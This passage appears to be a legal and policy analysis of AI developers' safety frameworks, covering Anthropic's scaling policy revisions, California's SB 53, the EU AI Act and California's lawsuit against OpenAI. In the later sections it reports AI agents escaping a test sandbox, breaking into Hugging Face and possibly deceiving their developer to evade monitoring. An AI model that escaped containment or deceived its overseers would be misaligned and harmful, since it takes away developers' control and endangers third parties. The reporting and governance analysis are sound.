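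Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic would resolve "unintentionally ambiguous" passages by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. This is closer to a self-judging clause than anything OpenAI could cite in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a reviewer could still have asked whether a passage was ambiguous and whether the ambiguity was unintended.

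The power to amend had fewer limits. Anthropic could change any part of the policy, but it had to publish the new text before it took effect and log the differences. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry remain demanding. A developer whose models can automate AI research should make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not use them to cause a catastrophe. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, alignment assessments and published reports.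 The company says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. The policy also drops its earlier promises to pause training and delete weights.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally, and it promised to work towards having outside experts review these reports. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grades its own progress on them, though it described the goals as "not hard commitments".

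Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. By September 2026 it had made four smaller revisions to the policy, most recently version 3.4 on 8 July.

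### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is his personal account of the reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds associated with ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from states that soon, except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by something nearly as drastic.

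Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a model had crossed the line could be "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky thought such a declaration would do the public little good, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". But he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since his account supports a change he had wanted for about a year. But few employees would admit this about their own company's safety assessments, which gives the account some weight. A statement by Anthropic on 10 February 2026 also supports part of it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To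 avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Pressure on subjective judgments is a problem for any test of honest belief, because an employee who knows that one answer would halt the company may sincerely come to believe the other. The old burden of proof partly addressed this by requiring the company to treat a threshold as crossed when in doubt, but the same people decided whether any doubt remained.

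Karnofsky's other argument concerns a period he calls a grey zone, when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot persuade anyone else that it is high. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a pause during such a period would look like crying wolf and so would do little to bring about regulation.

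### Why good-faith review does not reach a rewrite

Suppose Anthropic had found in January 2026 that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, and had then trained a stronger one without ASL-4 security. A reviewer could have compared this conduct with version 2.2 and asked whether any honest reading allowed it. If Anthropic had done the same in March, the reviewer would have found no promise to pause in the policy then in force. Under the good-faith test from Russia's case, a party must have a genuine and plausible reason for departing from an obligation, but it needs no reason once it has lawfully removed the obligation.

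One could extend good faith to amendments by treating the power to amend as a discretion with its own purpose. No court has done this for a safety framework, but Judge Keith's stricter reading of good faith, which bars using a power for the wrong purpose, suggests how it might work. Anthropic has said it revises the policy as it learns more about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards. Replacing a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing serves that purpose, but removing one because a model is about to cross it does not.

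Anthropic has written a similar rule for its Roadmap, saying it will "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Version 3.0 itself would have been somewhat hard to justify under this rule, because in Karnofsky's account, a large part of the case for the change is that Anthropic could not reach ASL-4 in time. But the word "simply" leaves room for changes that also have other reasons, and Karnofsky gives one that concerns the policy's purpose. He argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer.

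Some of these concerns had been raised by 2023. METR's first post on such policies, published that year, warned that cautious developers might slow down while others rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause. Karnofsky suspected in 2023 that protecting weights against states would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he says he did not expect people to treat the policies as hard unilateral commitments that were very difficult to change. The rewrite therefore looks more like a correction of the original design than a response to new evidence about AI.

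The WTO panel's warning about relabelling fits the rewrite less well. Anthropic would have been relabelling if it had dropped the pause to protect its revenue and called this a safety measure. But Karnofsky openly acknowledges the commercial damage, and makes the contestable argument that companies should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain".

The timing also favours Anthropic somewhat, because it changed the policy before declaring that any model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. A sceptic can reply that a company is still avoiding a consequence if it expects to reach a threshold within two years and removes the consequence first. An amendment is easier to defend if the company would have made it even with no model near the threshold. Karnofsky's long-standing doubts about unilateral pauses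 are some evidence that he would have made it anyway, but they do not show what persuaded the board.

A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had never committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Lauterpacht made a similar objection to the French declaration in Norwegian Loans. Anthropic was slightly more constrained than France, because it needed its board's approval and had to publish the new text, while France could decide after a dispute had begun that the dispute was domestic.

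People may also have relied on the old promise. The same critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, an independent research group on AI governance, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

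A notice period like that in the 1956 treaty between Nicaragua and the United States would have given those people some protection, but Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

### Clauses about competitors

Version 2.2 already had an escape clause, in another footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a comparable clause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reports that this clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind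 added a related provision in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets it consider its marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model.

Outsiders can partly check the condition in these clauses. A competitor's release is a public event, much as a war is, and outsiders can compare the competitor's published safeguards. It is harder to check whether a competitor is about to pass a threshold, since the evidence may be rumours about an unreleased model. OpenAI's condition, as Zhu describes it, is therefore easier to review than the one in Anthropic's old footnote.

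The clauses resemble rebalancing in trade, but a retaliatory tariff hurts exporters in the country that started the dispute. When a developer lowers its safeguards, the added risk falls mostly on the public, which did nothing to provoke it. The relaxations can also spread. If one developer releases a model without a safeguard and a second lowers its own in response, a third can cite both. Even the first developer could later cite the others if, as in Russia's case, it does not matter who caused the emergency.

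Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes proceeding with development the default, where the company previously needed an exception to proceed. Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary in two situations. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a model over the AI research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. The second is that it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the first situation, the duty to delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

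Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards if it did not know what its competitors were doing. Under version 3.4, it has no duty to delay in that case, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Schill and Briese's version of the good-faith test includes proper fact-finding, so a developer acting in good faith would at least have to look for that information.

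### Silent revision

Anthropic defended ending the pause at length, but a rewrite also changes many smaller promises. Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and measured how many changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

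Zhu then classed each material change as announced, partially announced or silent. Meta stated in its changelog that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change was announced. Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, but not that the interval had doubled from six months to twelve, so that change was partially announced. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, so Zhu classed that change as silent.

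Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes; the other four were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate counts partial announcements as silence:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

The rewrite that produced version 3.0 was close to these averages. It made 86 material changes. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic did not identify 58 of them under the strict measure, or 27 under the lenient one. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without connecting the two in its account.

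Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting all of them as strengthenings lowers the share to about 48%. This count is too generous, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a company "may" do something, but it shows that developers were also adding to their frameworks. Under the strict measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference almost disappears under the lenient measure, because developers mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one. They were less likely to reveal that the commitment had become weaker.

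No human other than Zhu checked the coding, which is a serious weakness. Claude models did the first pass with Zhu, repeated it and served as second coders, so an Anthropic product helped to judge Anthropic's policy. On announcements, two of the models agreed with the final codes at a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate deserves much less confidence.

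Some individual codes are also debatable. Zhu codes Anthropic's 2024 revision as silently replacing a promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", but version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training until ASL-3 security was in place. The overall rate also depends on the unit counted, and the strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

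A developer that wants credit for amending its commitments openly has to show readers what it amended. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Not mentioning a change isn't evidence of bad faith, and Zhu makes no claim about motives.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has also reworded the most important threshold in its current policy. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it rewrote the threshold again, and the main test is now whether Anthropic can "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. AI must also plausibly explain much of the increase,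 and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, so a measure that normally multiplies by 9 each year would have to multiply by 81.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, so it would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other factors had slowed. That is a sensible reason, but the revision took effect only a week before 15 July, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its August Risk Report.

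In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

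The public and private versions of the August report apparently differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two "plausible". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

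The public sentence would pass a test of honesty, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. It fits less well with Anthropic's promise in version 3.4 that its Risk Reports would be "direct, candid, and informative". Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could hardly have shown, with an estimate of 1.97 and wide uncertainty, that its models were far below a threshold of two. It would therefore have had to treat them as over the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

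METR also made its own estimate after working inside the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its baseline began in March 2024, so the estimate does not exactly match Anthropic's definition, but it puts the company close to the threshold.

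On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The July wording allows that, because expecting a doubling is enough. But the same wording was in force in August, so if Anthropic already expected the doubling then, it had met the threshold without saying so. Only its internal forecasts from that month could show whether it expected the doubling.

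Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once a finding no longer triggered an unreasonable penalty. The November statement is some evidence for this, since under version 2.2 a similar finding would have required at least ASL-4 security. But Anthropic also wrote the more guarded August report under the new policy, and by November it faced METR's published estimate and the legal risk of misleading investors.

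### Redaction and the right to withhold information

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Article XXI(a) of the GATT gives states a comparable right to withhold information, but only to protect their essential security interests. Anthropic's grounds for redacting its Risk Reports are wider and include public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legal duties, in a list that is expressly incomplete. Anthropic may therefore redact a passage purely to protect its business, but the terms of Article XXI(a) would not cover a state that withheld a document merely to help its steelmakers.

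The reason Anthropic gave METR could serve both commercial and safety purposes, because details of how AI speeds up research might help competitors catch up and might also hasten a dangerous race. No court has applied the plausibility test to such a redaction, but this one would probably pass, because the reason fits the kind of evidence withheld. The same reason would not explain leaving out the private report's statement that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two, which reveals no technique a competitor could use. The statement does show that Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold.

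Anthropic accepts procedural duties that Article XXI(a) does not impose on states. It discloses the existence of each redaction in a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason. In a full external review, the reviewer sees a nearly complete text and judges whether the redactions strike "a reasonable balance" between the company's interests and the public's, which is a stricter standard than good faith. The World Court had no comparable review of the French file to rely on in Djibouti v. France.

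However, the duty to hold a full review depends on two judgments by Anthropic. The company must conclude that a model covered by the report has crossed the research threshold, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust must judge the report "significantly redacted". The Trust can also request a review itself, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so management cannot easily keep the question to itself.

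A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. The February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey whose results it only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit the underlying evidence. A rule that covers only redactions gives a company a reason to put less in the report.

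## Good faith in California's and the European Union's AI rules

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework could be criticized, but it faced no law written to enforce such promises. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Union's regulator gained the power to fine developers that August. Both systems use good faith, but not as the WTO panel did in Russia's case.

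### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses internally.

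The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer may set a threshold as high as it likes, provided it publishes the threshold and then follows its own rule.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The natural reading is that the 30 days run from the change, so a company could apply a weaker rule at once and explain it a month later. The law does not define an adequate justification. It also does not expressly require a developer to identify which promises it has weakened, which Zhu's study found developers often fail to do.

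The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

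### The exception for good-faith statements

This ban does not apply to a misleading statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis for the California Assembly lists this exception among late amendments to the bill. The same amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The word "and" means that SB 53 protects a statement only if it is reasonable as well as honest. Suppose a developer's head of safety announces that the company has run every test its framework requires. The head of safety believes this, but has ignored two messages from engineers reporting that half the tests crashed. A reviewer who asked only about honesty would have to accept the statement. SB 53 does not protect it, because nobody who had received those messages could reasonably have made it.

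Conversely, an executive would fail the first condition, honesty, by saying that a model is safe while privately knowing that an outside laboratory had tested the wrong model, even if the laboratory's clean report made the statement reasonable. Because a developer needs both honesty and reasonable grounds, the exception is harder to meet than the test Russia passed, under which a measure only had to be "not implausible", and is closer to the reasonableness review that the World Court applied to Japan's whaling programme. The words "under the circumstances" protect the developer from hindsight, since a court must consider what the company knew or should have known when it spoke.

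The exception covers only statements. It begins "[t]his subdivision", and that subdivision contains only the two bans on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in another subdivision, and the penalty section lists a failure to comply separately from a forbidden statement. Under the text as written, a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake has still broken the law. No court has ruled on this.

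The same release can therefore lead to different results. For example, a developer might release a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, then announce that it has complied.

| What the developer knew | Breach of the framework | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| It believed, on good evidence, that the safeguard was working | Yes | No, because the exception applies |
| It believed this but had not checked | Yes | Yes |
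| It knew that the safeguard was missing | Yes | Yes |

The developer's state of mind could still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

If a company must strictly follow its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to write a looser one. A developer cannot break a rule that it "may" apply a safeguard. If a framework makes everything depend on the company's overall judgment, as xAI's has since June 2026, a court would first have to decide what complying with it means. The court would probably require the company to actually make the judgment, and to make it honestly. It would then be reviewing the company's good faith because of the framework's wording, although the legislature did not provide for such review for this duty.

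### Who enforces the law and what the public can see

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a release without a required safeguard might be one violation or many.

The public can read the framework, the justifications for changes and a report on each new model. For large developers, that report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public cannot read these. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal models public. Reports of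 serious incidents and reports from employees are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents.

SB 53 protects employees who take evidence of a violation to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are the most likely to know whether a finding was honest. An engineer on another team who saw the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

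Developers may redact what they publish only where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The statute does not add "in the developer's opinion", so a Californian judge could decide necessity afresh, as the World Court did in Nicaragua v. United States, though none has yet had to. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so a judge could later compare the two versions.

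The duty to report incidents has wider gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED, developers have to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

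This is probably right about the outcome, but the statute is less clear. It also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Lawyers could disagree about whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely exploited a flaw in its software. The developer makes the first decision, and if it decides that no report is due, the state may never learn that there was a question.

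### Separate compliance documents

SB 53 made a company's framework enforceable by the state, and the largest developers responded by writing a second document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

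Companies have respectable reasons for keeping two documents. The law requires a framework to address ten listed topics, and a policy written for engineers may not cover them in a form a regulator can use. A company that faced penalties for missing any published goal would also stop publishing ambitious ones. Having two documents lets it promise the state only what it is sure of delivering while still publishing its more ambitious goals.

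The drawback is that readers may mistake the voluntary document for the binding one. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, it based the accusation on the Preparedness Framework. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could reply that a different document is legally binding.

That reply might fail because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. But the law refers throughout to a single framework that covers all ten topics, which suggests that the developer may choose which document that is. A court might also use the Preparedness Framework to interpret the compliance document, since OpenAI says the compliance document applies parts of it.

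Even if the company's choice settles the matter, the voluntary policy has some legal force. A developer that falsely said it had followed the policy could violate the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the good-faith exception would apply to a claim under that ban, and not to a claim for breach of the compliance document. A developer that moves a promise from the compliance document to the voluntary policy therefore replaces a duty to keep the promise with a duty to speak honestly and reasonably about it.

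### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Vinyas's summary of the claims, in *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), lists nuisance, deception and unfair practices, but no claim under SB 53.

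The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having "misled the public" and of failing to supervise its tests.

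The complaint gives no reason for leaving SB 53 aside, but the remedies may be one. SB 53 provides only a financial penalty for breaking a framework. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. These penalties might total less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. They would come to $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reportedly admitted as one violation by each defendant, though courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements.

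Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to argue about which document binds OpenAI or what that document means. Whether something is a public nuisance depends on the harm or danger to the community, whatever the company promised. Those promises still matter as evidence of deception. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had strong monitoring and secure test environments.

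Good faith protects a company less under California's Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts ask whether a business's statements are likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a statement that was honest and reasonable, and therefore lawful under SB 53, could in principle still violate the Unfair Competition Law if it was likely to mislead. OpenAI could argue that the legislature is unlikely to have written a good-faith exception that the state can avoid by suing under another statute. But the legislature also wrote that SB 53 relieves nobody of duties under existing law.

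OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The first point is fair, since other developers have reported similar incidents, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

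The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Xinhua reports that the company had made 27 incidents public, about a third of those it admitted to investigators. A company may publish only its more serious incidents, so the difference does not prove deception, but it would be misleading if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were all of them. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI acted in good faith, since Schill and Briese's version of the test depends on a record a judge can examine. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

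Days before the state sued, four nonprofits also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce. They argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these companies' AI systems and that the companies know it. If a court accepted that, it would hardly matter whether a developer had followed its framework, because following it would not have made the models safe. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must first show that they lost money or property.

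### The European Union's year of good faith

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly, so the regulator does not depend on what a developer chose to promise. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the Union have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

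When the code came out, the European Commission promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, its AI Office would not regard a company as having broken the code if it signed but did not carry out every commitment at once. The office would treat the company as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance.

In treaty law, a state can fail the test of good faith. The AI Office instead presumed good faith from a company's signature and did not require the company to give reasons for falling short. This grace period made sense for a new code whose commitments took time to put into practice, but it offers no guidance on how to tell whether a company failed honestly or because failing suited it.

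The Commission can now enforce the duties. It can demand documents and information, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can also ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

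The Commission may impose a fine only if the company broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer that honestly misjudged a risk can therefore be fined if it was careless, but has a defence if it took proper care. SB 53's duty to follow a framework does not, on its face, offer this defence. The Commission's decision is not final either, because the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

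The code is also stricter about changes to a framework. Signatories must record how and why they changed it, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of adopting the new version, though the public may see only a summary.

### New York's stricter draft

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed included a duty that does not depend on the developer's own text. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the Act required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argued that this would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

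Under that text, a developer with a weak framework could not have defended itself by showing it had followed that framework. A judge would have asked whether the release was reasonable, much as the World Court asked about Japan's whaling permits. The judge would also have had to decide how much catastrophic risk is reasonable, which neither companies nor governments had agreed on in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the version ARI praised is an alternative to New York's current requirements.

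### The three systems compared

No court has applied the WTO test to SB 53 or the AI Act, so the comparison in this table rests on their texts.

| | WTO test in Russia's case | SB 53 | EU AI Act since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides afresh | Whether a war or emergency existed | Whether the developer followed its framework, and whether its statements were misleading | Whether the company met the Act's duties |
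| Effect of good faith | Limits the state's discretion | Protects a statement if it was also reasonable | No protection for a careless breach |
| Reasons owed | Enough to show that the security interest is real | A justification for material changes and redactions | Documents, information and access to the model on request |
| Who judges | A WTO panel | A Californian court, if the Attorney General sues | The Commission, then the Court of Justice |

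The objective conditions differ most. Russia could not rewrite the conditions in Article XXI. Under SB 53, a court can decide whether a developer crossed its own threshold, but the developer wrote that threshold and can raise it before the next release. Developers cannot change their duties under the AI Act in this way, though the Commission has considerable room to interpret terms such as "systemic risk".

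California's courts have stronger powers over evidence than a WTO panel, because the Attorney General can issue subpoenas and ask a judge to enforce them. But a WTO member harmed by another member's security measure can bring its own case, while a person harmed when a developer breaks its safety framework must rely on the Attorney General to enforce SB 53.

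## Whether the good-faith test carries over from states to AI developers

Neither California nor the European Union uses good faith to limit a party that judges its own case, the way the WTO panel did. No court has argued for applying it to AI developers in that way. The argument for doing so is reconstructed here from the treaty cases and has three premises.

1. A commitment can bind a party that judges its own compliance, as long as others can identify abuse of that judgment.
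2. An outsider can identify abuse without replacing the party's judgment with its own.
3. The reasons for deferring to states apply well enough to AI developers.

Outsiders should review developers' judgments for good faith, and go no further, if three conditions hold: self-judged commitments still bind developers, someone can detect abuse, and the case for deferring to states also applies to developers. If either of the first two fails, good-faith review is pointless. If only the third fails, review still makes sense but should be stricter than the review states get.

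### Whether a self-judged promise binds

Lauterpacht thought a promise was empty if the promisor alone could decide what it required. Later courts avoided that result because their jurisdiction came from another source. Californian courts now have jurisdiction over the frameworks that SB 53 requires, but no court has equivalent power over a purely voluntary promise. A self-judged promise is therefore legally binding only if a statute, treaty or contract gives someone else the power to judge compliance.

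A promise may also bind in a looser sense, if breaking it would harm the party that made it. In *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception*, Alford (2012) asked why governments rarely invoked Article XXI in bad faith, even though their practice at the time suggested that no tribunal could review them. He offered fear of sanctions, respect for the rule and self-interest as possible explanations. But he also noted that governments often do not need the exception, because WTO rules give them other lawful ways to pursue their national interests. AI developers have an even easier alternative, since they can rewrite their own rules. Rare use of an exception is therefore weak evidence that a promise binds a government or a developer.

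More direct evidence about companies comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

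A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so the scores do not mean that the companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Most companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but a company may have good reason not to describe its security in public.

Wang and colleagues also criticised companies that declared their own compliance. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security holes, as encouraging outsiders to report flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues argue that companies further undermine the commitments when they claim compliance "based on their unilateral judgment" without showing how they complied.

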